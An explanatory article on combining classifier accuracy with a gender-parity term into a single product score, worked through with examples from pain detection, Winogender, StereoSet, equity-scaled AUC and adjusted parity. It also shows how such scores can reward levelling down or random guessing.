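# Scoring classifiers by accuracy multiplied by gender parity: how the score works and what it hides

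## What do accuracy and gender parity measure, and why combine them?

A product score rates a classifier with a single number by multiplying a measure of its accuracy by a measure of how evenly it treats two groups of people, here women and men. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. A binary classifier uses two classes, one positive and one negative, such as pain and no pain, or fake voice and genuine voice. The measure of even treatment, called the parity term, is 1 when the two groups fare equally and falls as the gap between them grows. Both factors normally lie between 0 and 1, so the product is high only when both are high. There is no standard formula, and published scores differ in the accuracy measure, the parity measure or both, so a product score means little unless its writer states which measures it uses.

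### From counts to rates

Both factors come from a confusion matrix, a count of the right and wrong predictions of each kind. Green, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms for Pain Detection*, published separate matrices for women and men. Their data were video frames of 25 people with shoulder pain, 13 women and 12 men, and they counted a frame as showing pain whenever a standard coding of facial movements came out above zero. One of their four models, a support vector machine (an older learning method that fits a boundary between two classes), produced these counts on 9,700 test frames:

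| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Pain, and the model predicts pain (true positives) | 1,023 | 450 |
| Pain, but the model predicts none (false negatives) | 108 | 103 |
| No pain, but the model predicts pain (false positives) | 39 | 29 |
| No pain, and the model predicts none (true negatives) | 3,713 | 4,235 |

These counts give five rates. Accuracy is the share of all frames that the model classifies correctly, which is 97.0% for women (4,736 of 4,883) and 97.3% for men (4,685 of 4,817). The selection rate is the share of all frames that it marks as showing pain, correctly or not, which is 21.7% for women and 9.9% for men. The true positive rate is the share of frames showing pain that it marks as such, which is 90.5% for women (1,023 of 1,131) and 81.4% for men (450 of 553). The false positive rate is the share of painless frames that it marks as showing pain, which is 1.0% for women and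 0.7% for men. Precision is the share of frames marked as showing pain that do show it, which is 96.3% for women and 93.9% for men.

Each common definition of group fairness requires one or two of these rates to be equal across groups. In the formulas below, Y is the true label, Ŷ is the prediction, and 1 is the positive class.

- Accuracy parity requires equal accuracy for each group: P(Ŷ = Y | women) = P(Ŷ = Y | men).
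- Demographic parity requires an equal selection rate, whatever the true labels: P(Ŷ = 1 | women) = P(Ŷ = 1 | men).
- Equal opportunity requires an equal true positive rate: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, women) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, men).
- Equalized odds requires equal true positive and equal false positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, women) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, men), for y = 1 and for y = 0.
- Predictive parity requires equal precision: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, women) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, men).

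Authors use different names for the same measure. Beretta et al. (2019), in *The invisible power of fairness. How machine learning shapes democracy*, list "accuracy parity", which Defrance and De Bie call "overall accuracy equality" in *Maximal Fairness* (2023). The word "parity" alone is also ambiguous. Foulds and Pan (2020), in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, note that "statistical parity" and "demographic parity" usually refer to outcomes, not error rates.

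Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates as well as the equal true positive rates that equal opportunity requires. *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* (Fursule, Kshirsagar and Avila, 2026) shows why the added condition can matter. It treated "fake" as the positive class. One detector it tested caught 47.4% of fake female voices and 36.0% of fake male ones, so on true positives alone it protected women better. But it also flagged 35.7% of genuine female voices as fake, against 27.1% of genuine male ones. A voice login built on that detector would wrongly reject a larger share of women than of men.

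Demographic parity is the only one of the five definitions that ignores the true labels. In the pain data, the base rate, or share of frames that show pain, is 23.2% for women and 11.5% for men. A classifier that got every frame right would reproduce this difference and so fail demographic parity. The textbook chapter *Group Fairness Metrics* explains that this happens to any perfect classifier when base rates differ.

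The other four definitions take the labels as correct, and that assumption can fail too. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, examined short texts, each written about a known emotion and then labelled by other people. The labellers got 27.8% of the labels wrong for men's texts and 23.6% for women's. If a benchmark treats such labels as the truth, a classifier that copies the labellers' mistakes will look more accurate, and more equally accurate for men and women, than it is.

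### From rates to a parity term

Exact equality almost never occurs in real data, so a product score needs a measure of how far apart the groups are. There are two usual ways to get one. The difference form is one minus the gap, where the gap is the absolute difference between the women's rate and the men's. The ratio form divides the smaller rate by the larger. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to an open-source software library for such measurements, describes both comparisons: a difference of 0 means parity, and so does a ratio of 1. For the pain classifier they give:

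| Rate | Women | Men | One minus the gap | Smaller ÷ larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.0% | 97.3% | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Selection rate | 21.7% | 9.9% | 0.882 | 0.457 |
| True positive rate | 90.5% | 81.4% | 0.909 | 0.900 |
| False positive rate | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.996 | 0.654 |
| Precision | 96.3% | 93.9% | 0.976 | 0.975 |

The difference and ratio forms nearly agree when both rates are high but can differ widely when both are low. The false positive rates are less than half a percentage point apart, so the difference form gives 0.996. But the women's rate is about one and a half times the men's, so the ratio form gives 0.654. Both are correct, because the difference form measures how many more people in a hundred suffer the error, while the ratio form measures how many times as likely one group is to suffer it.

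The ratio also depends on whether it compares true positive rates or miss rates. True positive rates of 90.5% and 81.4% give a ratio of 0.900, while the corresponding miss rates, 9.5% and 18.6%, give 0.513 for the same predictions. The difference between the two rates is 9.1 points in both cases.

Foulds and Pan connect the ratio form to the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines. Under that rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. According to Fairlearn, the 80% threshold is not valid outside that setting and should not be used there. A parity term of 0.8 therefore has no special meaning in a product score.

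Smaller choices also change the result. *FairSSL* (2025), a paper on learning from several kinds of data at once, always divides the women's rate by the men's. Its ratio can therefore exceed 1, and a product score that used it unchanged would reward an imbalance whenever women had the higher rate. Equalized odds produces two gaps, one for each error rate, but the score needs a single number. Fairlearn keeps the larger gap, which is 9.1 points for the pain classifier. Green and colleagues report the average, which is 4.7 points for the same model.

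Neither form shows which group fares worse, because an absolute difference has no sign and the ratio always puts the smaller rate on top. That group may not be women. Smirnov and colleagues also ran sentiment and emotion classifiers on more than a million social media posts whose writers had tagged their own mood. Error rates were consistently higher for men's posts, and they were not significantly higher for women's posts in any comparison planned in advance.

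### Why neither number is enough

Over the whole test set the pain classifier is 97.1% accurate. It nevertheless misses 18.6% of the men's pain frames, about twice the share that it misses for women. Accuracy hardly registers this, because 88.5% of the men's frames show no pain and the model gets nearly all of those right. Suppose someone altered it so that it never reported pain in a man. It would still be right on 88.5% of the men's frames, and its overall accuracy would be 92.8%. (With only 12 men in the data, the miss rate describes this test and should not be read as a finding about men in general.)

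In other cases the groups differ in accuracy, and the overall figure hides the difference. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) includes a test of programs that classify gender from artificially generated faces. In one comparison, accuracy was 100% on men's faces and 76.5% on women's. With equal numbers of each, overall accuracy would be about 88%, which doesn't show that all the errors were on women's faces.

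Parity has the opposite weakness, since a classifier can score perfectly on it and still be useless for detecting pain. If a coin flip decides whether each frame shows pain, then over many frames the accuracy, selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate all approach 50% for both women and men. The coin therefore satisfies accuracy parity, demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. It fails predictive parity because its precision equals the base rate, which differs between women and men. Parity alone would give the coin a score of 1, while multiplying parity by accuracy gives it 0.5.

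The same thing happened with real language models in 2019. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) presented a benchmark of eight language-understanding tasks and added an existing set of sentences, called Winogender, as a diagnostic. Each sentence mentions someone by occupation and another person, and contains a pronoun that refers to one of them. In an example from *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?* (Tal, Magar and Schwartz, 2022), an engineer tells a client that she will need more time to finish a project. The model takes the sentence and a statement about whom the pronoun refers to, and predicts whether the statement follows. Every sentence has a second version that differs only in the gender of the pronoun, and the right answer is the same for both.

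The gender parity score is the percentage of these pairs for which the model gives the same prediction for both examples. Wang and colleagues warned that a system can get a perfect parity score "by guessing the same class for all examples". They called a high score meaningless without high accuracy, so they reported the two side by side. The last column below shows the product of the two, which was not part of the benchmark.

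| | Gender parity score | Accuracy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most frequent class | 100.0 | 50.0 | 0.500 |
| BERT, a 2018 language model from Google | 97.8 | 51.7 | 0.506 |
| BERT with extra training on related tasks | 99.4 | 51.4 | 0.511 |
| Human annotators (estimate) | 99.3 | 99.7 | 0.990 |

The constant guess ranks first on parity alone, and the better-trained BERT ranks slightly above the humans. Multiplying parity by accuracy gives all three machine entries scores near 0.5, close to their accuracy on a two-way choice. Later models learned the task. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (Shavrina and Malykh, 2021) lists the average of accuracy and parity for leading systems as of May 2021. The highest model average was 98.75, against 99.5 for humans. Since parity cannot exceed 100, that model's accuracy must have been at least 97.5%.

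A good parity score on Winogender is weak evidence of fairness, even when accuracy is also high. Wang and colleagues held that a poor score clearly shows gender bias, but a good score does not rule it out. Their version of the test also covered only male and female pronouns. *WinoPron* (2024), which revised the sentences and added more pronouns and grammatical forms, found that models were mostly not robust to a change of pronoun.

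### Swapping the gender and comparing the groups

Winogender's parity differs from the equality of group rates defined above. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (2021) separates the two as counterfactual fairness, which compares versions of the same sentence, and group fairness, which compares a statistic across groups. For example, a model might be right only about "he" in one Winogender pair and only about "she" in another. Its accuracy across the two pairs is 50% for each pronoun, so accuracy parity holds exactly, but its gender parity score is zero because its answer changed with the pronoun both times.

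On a test made entirely of such pairs, answering alike within every pair does guarantee equal rates for the two pronouns, provided the right answer is also the same within every pair. Ordinary data aren't paired this way, so neither property guarantees the other. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) gives the example of two identity terms that never occur in the same kinds of sentence. A model could be right about every sentence in the data, and so satisfy equalized odds, yet be wrong whenever the terms were swapped. Another model could give the same answer after every swap and still be right only about the sentences in which one of the terms normally occurs.

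Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, showed that whether counterfactual fairness and group fairness coincide depends on how the data came about. In their analysis, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity in a setting with measurement error, and to equalized odds when the true label influenced which cases entered the data. Where these causal assumptions hold, comparing group rates can substitute for the counterfactual comparison, which nobody can make directly. The pain study would need such assumptions because its video frames of men have no counterparts showing a woman with the same face and the same pain.

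## Which published scores multiply accuracy by parity?

Every product score has the same general form:

score = A × P

A is a measure of accuracy and P is a parity term. Computing A × P requires choosing the accuracy measure, the rate to compare between groups, how to turn a gap into a parity term, and whether to subtract what blind guessing would score. These choices can affect the result more than the classifier does. The pain classifier described above is 97.1% accurate. Multiplying that by one minus its accuracy gap gives 0.97. Using the gap in true positive rates instead gives 0.88, and using the ratio of selection rates gives 0.44, all for the same predictions.

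Three published scores multiply a performance measure by a parity term: the idealized CAT score for language models, equity-scaled AUC for medical classifiers, and adjusted parity for classifiers in general. Researchers have applied all three to race as well as gender. No score defined exactly as accuracy times gender parity has become standard, but adjusted parity comes closest to that definition when it compares women and men.

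### The idealized CAT score

*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) tests for stereotypes in language models, which are programs that estimate how probable a piece of text is. Each item in its Context Association Test (CAT) gives a context and three ways to complete or continue it, one stereotypical, one anti-stereotypical and one meaningless. In a gender item about girls being "more ___ than boys", the options are "soft", "determined" and "fish". Of any two options, the one to which the model assigns the higher probability counts as its preference.

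Crowdworkers in the United States wrote the items. Five other workers then sorted each item's options, and the 83% of items on which at least three of them agreed were kept. The final set has 16,995 items, of which 2,022 concern gender and the rest profession, race or religion.

Two percentages come out of the test. The language modeling score (lms) is how often the model prefers a meaningful option to the meaningless one, and an ideal model scores 100. The stereotype score (ss) is how often it prefers the stereotypical option to the anti-stereotypical one, and an ideal model scores 50. Nadeem and colleagues wanted to combine the two in one number, the idealized CAT score (icat), and set three axioms for it:

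1. An ideal model, with an lms of 100 and an ss of 50, scores 100.
2. A fully biased model, with an ss of either 100 or 0, scores 0.
3. A random model, with an lms of 50 and an ss of 50, scores 50.

Their formula meets all three:

icat = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50

Suppose a model has an lms of 90 and an ss of 60. The smaller of 60 and 100 − 60 is 40, and 40/50 is 0.8, so the icat is 90 × 0.8 = 72. An ss of 40 would give the same result, because the formula penalises preferences for stereotypes and anti-stereotypes equally. The score runs from 0 to 100.

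The parity term here is the difference form from the previous section. The model picks the stereotype 60% of the time and the anti-stereotype 40% of the time, a gap of 20 points, so the parity term is 1 − 0.20 = 0.8. The ratio form (the smaller share divided by the larger) also satisfies the axioms, because they fix the parity term only where ss is 0, 50 or 100, and the two forms agree at those points. The ratio form would give this model a score of 90 × 40/60 = 60 instead of 72.

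The icat is also a product, but it measures something different from the other two scores. Its first factor is the ability to tell sense from nonsense, rather than to classify cases correctly. Its second factor compares two kinds of statement about a group, rather than a rate for women and a rate for men. The ss for a whole dataset is an average over the terms that name the groups, so a model that always chose the stereotype for half of those terms and never for the other half would have an ss of 50, which would not lower its icat.

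### Equity-scaled AUC

Many medical classifiers produce a risk score instead of a yes or no, and researchers often rate them by AUC, the area under the ROC curve. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing.

Equity-scaled AUC (ES-AUC) reduces this figure when the AUC of individual groups departs from the overall AUC. *FairCLIP* (2024), a paper on detecting the eye disease glaucoma from retinal images and clinical notes, credits the measure to Luo, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Harvard Glaucoma Fairness*, which presented a dataset for studying fairness in the same task. The formula is:

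ES-AUC = AUC / (1 + Σ |AUC − AUC<sub>g</sub>|)

AUC<sub>g</sub> is the AUC within group g. ES-AUC is a product score with A = AUC and P = 1/(1 + D), where D is the sum over all groups of the absolute difference between AUC<sub>g</sub> and the overall AUC. If the overall AUC is 0.85 and the two groups have AUCs of 0.82 and 0.88, D is 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06. The parity term is 1/1.06, or about 0.943, and the ES-AUC is about 0.80.

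*FairCLIP* argues for the measure on the grounds that neither fairness nor performance is sufficient alone in safety-critical medicine. It reports results for a glaucoma classifier built by further training CLIP, a general-purpose model that links images with text. Overall AUC was 81.19%, with 78.96% for women and 83.78% for men. The two groups' deviations from the overall AUC sum to 4.82 points, so the formula gives 81.19/1.0482 = 77.46. The published figure, an average over three training runs, is 77.47. The formula requires the deviations as fractions even when the AUC is a percentage. With an AUC of 85, entering two deviations of 3 percentage points as 3 and 3 would give 85/7, or about 12.

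When the overall AUC lies between those of the two groups, D equals the gap between them. That gap can't exceed 1, so the parity term can't fall below 0.5. The worst possible disparity would halve the AUC, whereas a fully biased model gets an icat of zero. In practice the reduction is smaller. If one group's AUC is 1 and the other's is 0.5, the level of guessing, the parity term is 1/1.5, or 0.667.

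The overall AUC need not lie between the two group AUCs, though, because it also depends on comparisons across groups, such as a man with glaucoma against a woman without it. For example, a classifier might give a risk score of 0.9 to every woman with the disease and 0.6 to every woman without it, but 0.5 to every man with it and 0.2 to every man without it. The ranking is perfect within each group, so both groups have an AUC of 1 and the gap is zero, but every man with glaucoma ranks below every woman without it. If the four sets of patients are equally large, a quarter of the comparisons between a patient with glaucoma and one without it are ranked wrongly, and the overall AUC is 0.75. Each group's AUC differs from the overall AUC by 0.25, so the ES-AUC is 0.75/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5.

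The penalty reflects a real problem, even though the two groups have identical results. Any single cut-off on the risk score would miss every man with glaucoma, raise a false alarm for every healthy woman, or both. The ES-AUC parity term is 1 only when each group's AUC equals the overall AUC, which is stricter than requiring the groups' AUCs to equal each other.

### Variants of the equity-scaled score

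Several papers use the name "equity scaling" for a score with a different denominator. *Fair Distillation* (2024), on medical imaging, divides by one plus the mean of the deviations instead of their sum. *FairMedFM* (2024), a benchmark of large pretrained models for medical images, divides by one plus the standard deviation of the groups' AUCs. It applies the same scaling to the Dice score, a measure of how well a predicted outline overlaps the true one.

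The table gives results for all three versions at an overall AUC of 0.85. The standard deviations are population standard deviations, with no sample correction.

| Added to 1 in the denominator | Two groups: 0.82, 0.88 | Six groups: three at 0.82, three at 0.88 | Four groups: three at 0.87, one at 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of deviations | 0.802 | 0.720 | 0.759 |
| Mean deviation | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.825 |
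| Standard deviation | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.822 |

The sum grows with the number of groups even when the typical deviation stays the same. An ES-AUC for race with three groups therefore cannot be compared with one for gender with two, although papers often report them together. The mean and the standard deviation avoid this problem but give a smaller penalty. In the table, these two give the same penalty where half the groups are 0.03 above the overall figure and half are 0.03 below it. In the last column, where one group falls far behind the other three, the standard deviation gives a slightly larger penalty than the mean.

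*Fair Distillation* also reports two measures that divide disparity by performance, so lower values are better. One divides the difference between the highest and lowest group AUC by the overall AUC. For groups at 0.82 and 0.88 and an overall AUC of 0.85, it is 0.06/0.85, or 0.071. Both measures combine disparity and performance, as ES-AUC does, but they are not product scores in the sense used here, because a classifier with no disparity gets a perfect 0 however inaccurate it is.

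The original form, with the sum, is still in use. *Fair-MoE* (2025), which also works with retinal images and clinical notes, uses it to judge whether a gain in fairness has reduced performance too much. *FairEnc* (2026) uses it for glaucoma detection and also reports the difference in equalized odds, which covers the errors a patient would experience once someone sets a cut-off.

*People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) extends the score to systems that leave some cases to the AI alone and bring in clinicians for others. Coverage is the share of cases that the AI handles alone, from 0%, where clinicians make every prediction, to 100%, where the model does. The paper plots ES-AUC against coverage and reports the area under the curve. This single number combines accuracy, parity and the division of labour, and a reader can't recover any of the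 three from it.

### A minus sign in the denominator

Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, repeated the glaucoma experiments and did not confirm the claimed improvements. Their paper prints the ES-AUC formula with a minus sign:

AUC / (1 − Σ |AUC − AUC<sub>g</sub>|)

This would reward disparity. With an overall AUC of 0.85 and groups at 0.82 and 0.88, the score would be 0.85/0.94, or 0.904, higher than either group's AUC. If the groups moved apart to 0.75 and 0.95 while the overall AUC stayed at 0.85, the score would rise to 0.85/0.80, or 1.06.

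The minus sign is almost certainly a misprint, since *FairCLIP*, *Fair-MoE* and *FairEnc* all have a plus sign. Bakker and colleagues' own results also fit a plus sign. For CLIP without extra training on the glaucoma data, they give an overall AUC of 76.48%, with 80.11% for Asian patients, 73.38% for Black patients and 76.85% for White patients. The deviations from the overall AUC add up to 7.10 points. They report a score of 71.42, which nearly matches the 71.41 given by a plus sign and is far from the 82.33 given by a minus sign. Their code evidently used the right formula, but anyone who used the printed one in a new evaluation would rank unequal models above equal ones.

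### Adjusted parity

The idealized CAT score and ES-AUC both give 0.5 (or 50 out of 100) to a model that guesses at random. Adjusted parity gives such a model 0. Vowels and two colleagues introduced adjusted parity in 2020 to test whether a classifier performs consistently across domains, meaning different parts of the data. In *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (2025), Sahyouni, Vowels and colleagues extended it to any number of groups and applied it to gender. They used records from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

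Their formula is:

adjusted parity = (S̄ − S<sub>R</sub>) / (1 − S<sub>R</sub>) × (1 − σ/γ)

S̄ is the average accuracy over the groups, and S<sub>R</sub> is the accuracy of a random predictor. σ is the standard deviation of accuracy across the groups, and γ is the largest value σ could take.

The first factor rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0. With two classes, S<sub>R</sub> is 0.5, so 50% accuracy becomes 0, 75% becomes 0.5 and 100% becomes 1. With ten equally likely classes, S<sub>R</sub> is 0.1, so 50% accuracy becomes 0.44.

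The second factor is the parity term. For two groups, σ is half the accuracy gap and γ is 0.5, so σ/γ equals the gap and the term is one minus the gap. The constant γ matters when the number of groups is odd. Accuracies spread out most when half the groups are at 0 and half are at 1, but an odd number of groups can't split evenly. The maximum spread for N groups is then √(¼(1 − 1/N²)), which is 0.471 for three.

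A two-class classifier with accuracies of 82% for women and 88% for men has an average accuracy of 0.85, which the first factor rescales to 0.70. The parity term is 0.94, so the adjusted parity is 0.70 × 0.94 = 0.658. Without the correction for chance, the product would be 0.85 × 0.94 = 0.799. The coin flip from the previous section, which scored 0.5 when its accuracy was multiplied by its perfect parity, scores 0 with the correction. The stated range is 0 to 1, although a classifier that does worse than chance on average would get a negative score.

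The 2020 version, also called adjusted parity, can give a different result for the same classifier. Sahyouni and colleagues describe its formula as S̄(1 − 2σ), where S̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of accuracies rescaled for chance. On a two-class task, the rescaling turns 82% and 88% into 0.64 and 0.76, which doubles the gap. The parity term is then 0.88 instead of 0.94, and the score is 0.616. The 2025 paper rescales the average but calculates σ from the unscaled accuracies.

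The appendix of the 2025 paper gives a third version, without the division by 1 − S<sub>R</sub>. The example would then score 0.329, and even a perfect classifier would score only 0.5 on a two-class task. The paper's results can't have come from this version, because the highest adjusted parity in its table for the census data is 0.635. Since the parity term can't exceed 1, that score also requires an average accuracy over women and men of at least about 82%.

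Sahyouni and colleagues use balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of each class that the classifier gets right, because the correction for chance would not work as intended with ordinary accuracy. About 75.4% of the people in the census data earned $50,000 or less, so a classifier that predicted low earnings for everyone would be 75.4% accurate. The first factor would turn this into 0.51, even though the classifier has learned nothing about individuals. Its balanced accuracy is only 0.5, because it is right about all of the low earners and none of the high earners, so its adjusted parity is 0.

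They also turned the metric into a training objective. Ordinary accuracy jumps when a prediction flips from one class to the other, and gradual training methods can't follow jumps. Their "soft" version therefore replaces each yes-or-no prediction with the probability that the model assigns to it. They trained on a product because, in their view, a model could satisfy some earlier methods by doing equally badly for every group. In the experiments, however, they combined the metric with a standard accuracy loss and put an adjustable weight on the standard deviation, so the network learned to maximise a weighted variant of the published score.

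### A fairness score with no accuracy factor

Some benchmarks publish a parity term alone as their fairness score. *DermoGPT* (Ru, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests for AI models that interpret images of skin disease. The fairness test has 654 multiple-choice questions about patients with different skin types. Its score is the accuracy for the worst-served skin type divided by the accuracy for the best-served one, times 100. This is the ratio form of accuracy parity, and it does not include overall accuracy.

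The table shows the fairness score next to accuracy on another part of the benchmark, four-option diagnosis questions with images from DDI, an outside collection. The products in the last column are only an illustration, because they are not part of the benchmark and they combine results from two tests.

| | Fairness score | Accuracy on DDI questions | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general-purpose model | 97.3 | 54.9% | 0.534 |
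| Dermatologists | 94.0 | 86.0% | 0.808 |
| Nemotron-Nano, a smaller general-purpose model | 92.4 | 39.5% | 0.365 |
| DermoGPT after its first stage of training | 91.1 | 62.8% | 0.572 |

By the fairness score, Qwen2.5-VL-72B beats the dermatologists, and Nemotron-Nano beats a specialised model that answers far more of the diagnosis questions correctly. Multiplying by accuracy puts the dermatologists first and Nemotron-Nano last. A model that picked its answers at random would have a fairness score close to 100, higher than all four, just as the coin flip had perfect accuracy parity in the pain example. Ru and colleagues also report the accuracy for each skin-type group, which would show how inaccurate the random model was.

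## What does multiplication reward, and what does it punish?

Let A be the share of cases that a classifier gets right in a test with equal numbers of men and women. Let P be one minus the gap between its accuracy for men and its accuracy for women. Four invented classifiers show how the product A × P behaves:

| Classifier | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women | A | P | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
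| 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.512 |
| 4 (a coin flip) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Classifier 3 gets 80% of cases right but scores only 0.512, because it is far less accurate for women than for men. The coin flip is equally accurate for men and women but still comes last. The order of the top two is harder to defend, because classifier 2 beats classifier 1 even though classifier 1 is more accurate for both men and women.

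### The appeal of a product

If either factor is zero, the score is zero. A classifier that is right about every man and wrong about every woman gets half of all cases right, but its parity, P, is 0, so its score is 0. A classifier that is wrong about everyone has perfect parity but zero accuracy, so it also scores 0.

Equal relative gains also count equally. Classifier 3's score rises by 1% if either A rises by 1%, from 0.80 to 0.808, or P rises by 1%, from 0.64 to 0.6464. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on units. Expressing accuracy as a percentage multiplies every score by 100 but doesn't change their order, so an evaluator can combine the two measures without first putting them on a common scale.

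### The exchange rate

The formula still fixes how much accuracy a given amount of parity is worth. For small changes, losing one percentage point of accuracy leaves the score unchanged if the gap shrinks by P/A points. That is one point for classifier 1 (0.90/0.90), 0.8 points for classifier 3 (0.64/0.80), and 2 points for the coin flip. The lower P is relative to A, the more accuracy a developer can give up for each point of gap removed.

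Larger trades of accuracy for parity are easier to read off the score itself. A classifier with no gap has a P of 1, so its score equals its accuracy. Any other classifier therefore ties with a perfectly equal one whose accuracy matches its score. Classifier 1, at 0.81, ties with a classifier that is right 81% of the time for both men and women. Switching to that classifier would remove a 10-point gap but lower accuracy by 14 points for men and 4 for women. Classifier 3 ties with an equal classifier that is right 51.2% of the time, barely better than a coin flip.

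Exponents change the trade-off between accuracy and parity. In the general form A<sup>a</sup> × P<sup>b</sup>, a 1% gain in accuracy raises the score about as much as an a/b% gain in parity, so only the ratio of a to b affects the ranking.

| Formula | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A × P | 0.810 | 0.840 | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| A × P² | 0.729 | 0.840 | 0.328 | 0.500 |
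| A² × P | 0.729 | 0.706 | 0.410 | 0.250 |
| A³ × P | 0.656 | 0.593 | 0.328 | 0.125 |

Squaring parity puts the coin flip above classifier 3. Squaring accuracy puts classifier 1 above classifier 2, as does any choice of exponents a for accuracy and b for parity where a/b is above about 1.53. The idealized CAT score, equity-scaled AUC and adjusted parity have no exponents, which is the same as setting a = b = 1.

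### When better service lowers the score

A and P look like two separate quantities, but both come from the same two accuracies, so a change for either gender moves both. Write h for the accuracy of the better-served group and l for that of the other. Then A = (h + l)/2 and P = 1 − h + l, and multiplying them out gives:

score = ½ [h(1 − h) + l(1 + l)]

The score changes with l at the rate ½ + l, which is always positive, and with h at the rate ½ − h, which is negative when h exceeds 50%. For classifier 1, one more point of accuracy for women would raise the score by about 1.35 points. One more point for men would lower it by about 0.45 points, because it would add only half a point to average accuracy but take a full point off parity.

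The score therefore favours levelling down, which means making groups more equal by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. If someone degraded classifier 1 for men until it was right 85% of the time for both genders, its score would rise from 0.81 to 0.85. Classifier 2 is less accurate than classifier 1 for women as well as men, and it still scores higher. Any equal classifier with an accuracy between 81% and 85% would beat classifier 1 while being less accurate for both genders. For classifier 3 the range is wider, from 51.2% to 62%. A classifier that was right 55% of the time for everyone would beat it, despite being 43 points less accurate for men and 7 points less accurate for women.

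Two classifiers can also get the same score when one is more accurate for both men and women. Suppose the first has accuracies of 1.00 for men and 0.80 for women. Its A is 0.90 and its P is 0.80, so it scores 0.72. The second has accuracies of 0.85 and 0.75, which give an A of 0.80, a P of 0.90 and the same score of 0.72, although it is 15 points less accurate for men and 5 points less accurate for women.

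Unequal group sizes seldom remove the problem. If the better-served group makes up a share p of the test data, the score changes with h at the rate p × P − A. This is negative whenever overall accuracy is higher than p, so only a test set made up very largely of the better-served group escapes. With the ratio form of parity there is no escape at all. The score is then:

A × l/h = p × l + (1 − p) × l²/h

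The better-served group's accuracy, h, appears here only in a denominator, so any increase in it lowers the score as long as the worse-served group has members and its accuracy is above zero.

Equity-scaled AUC can behave the same way. If the overall AUC is the average of the two groups' AUCs, the score falls when the better-served group improves, provided the other group's AUC is above 0.5. Groups with AUCs of 0.95 and 0.85 would score 0.90/1.10, or 0.818, which is lower than the 0.84 that two groups at 0.84 would score.

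### The same problem in economics

Economists have long judged income distributions with formulas of this form. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank book, describes one kind, the "inequality-adjusted mean", which multiplies average income by one minus a measure of inequality. *Inequality, Welfare and Monotonicity* (Amiel and Cowell, 1997) works out when formulas that combine average income with inequality satisfy monotonicity, which requires the result to rise whenever somebody gains and nobody loses.

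Multiplying average income by (1 − G)/(1 + G) gives an index that can fall when one person gains and nobody loses. G is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when all incomes are equal. Suppose three people earn 4,500, 4,000 and 3,500. If the richest gets another 100 and the others' incomes don't change, average income rises from 4,000 to 4,033, but the index falls from 3,579 to 3,572.

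A simpler product, average income × (1 − G), passes the test. The economist Amartya Sen proposed it. For two people, it equals three quarters of the lower income plus one quarter of the higher, as Stark (2025) shows in *On a Transformation of the Gini Coefficient into a Well-Behaved Social Welfare*. It therefore rises whenever either person gains.

The two formulas differ in how heavily they penalise a gap. For two groups, Sen's product is average accuracy minus a quarter of the gap between their accuracies, while A × P is average accuracy minus A times the gap. Lowering the better-served group's accuracy to the other's level reduces average accuracy by half the gap, so it raises the score only if the penalty was more than half the gap. It therefore never raises Sen's product, but it raises A × P whenever average accuracy is above 50%.

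A large enough exponent on accuracy has a similar effect to a smaller penalty. For A<sup>a</sup> × P<sup>b</sup>, a gain for the better-served group raises the score when a/b is greater than 2A/P. That threshold is 2 for classifier 1 and 2.5 for classifier 3. If both groups have accuracies of at least 50%, the threshold never exceeds 3, so A³ × P never falls when either group improves. However, A³ × P gives parity much less weight, because a 1% gain in accuracy offsets about a 3% loss in parity.

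### Credit for guessing

The coin flip scores 0.50, almost as much as classifier 3, even though classifier 3 is more accurate for both genders. If classifier 3 classified 60% of women correctly instead of 62%, it would score 0.490 and rank below the coin flip.

Nadeem and colleagues designed the idealized CAT score so that a random model would get 50 out of 100. A language model that always chose sense over nonsense, but chose the stereotype three times out of four, would also get 50, so readers can't tell from the score alone whether a model is ignorant or biased.

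The credit for guessing grows when one class is much more common than the other. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the example of a rare cancer. A classifier that always predicts "no cancer" can be over 99% accurate, even though it misses every case. If the cancer is equally rare in men and women, that classifier has no accuracy gap, so its product score is also above 0.99, higher than the scores of all four classifiers in the table.

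When base rates differ between the genders, the parity term lowers the score, but often not by much. In the shoulder-pain data, a model that never predicted pain would be right on 76.8% of women's frames and 88.5% of men's. Its overall accuracy would be 82.6% and its product score 0.73.

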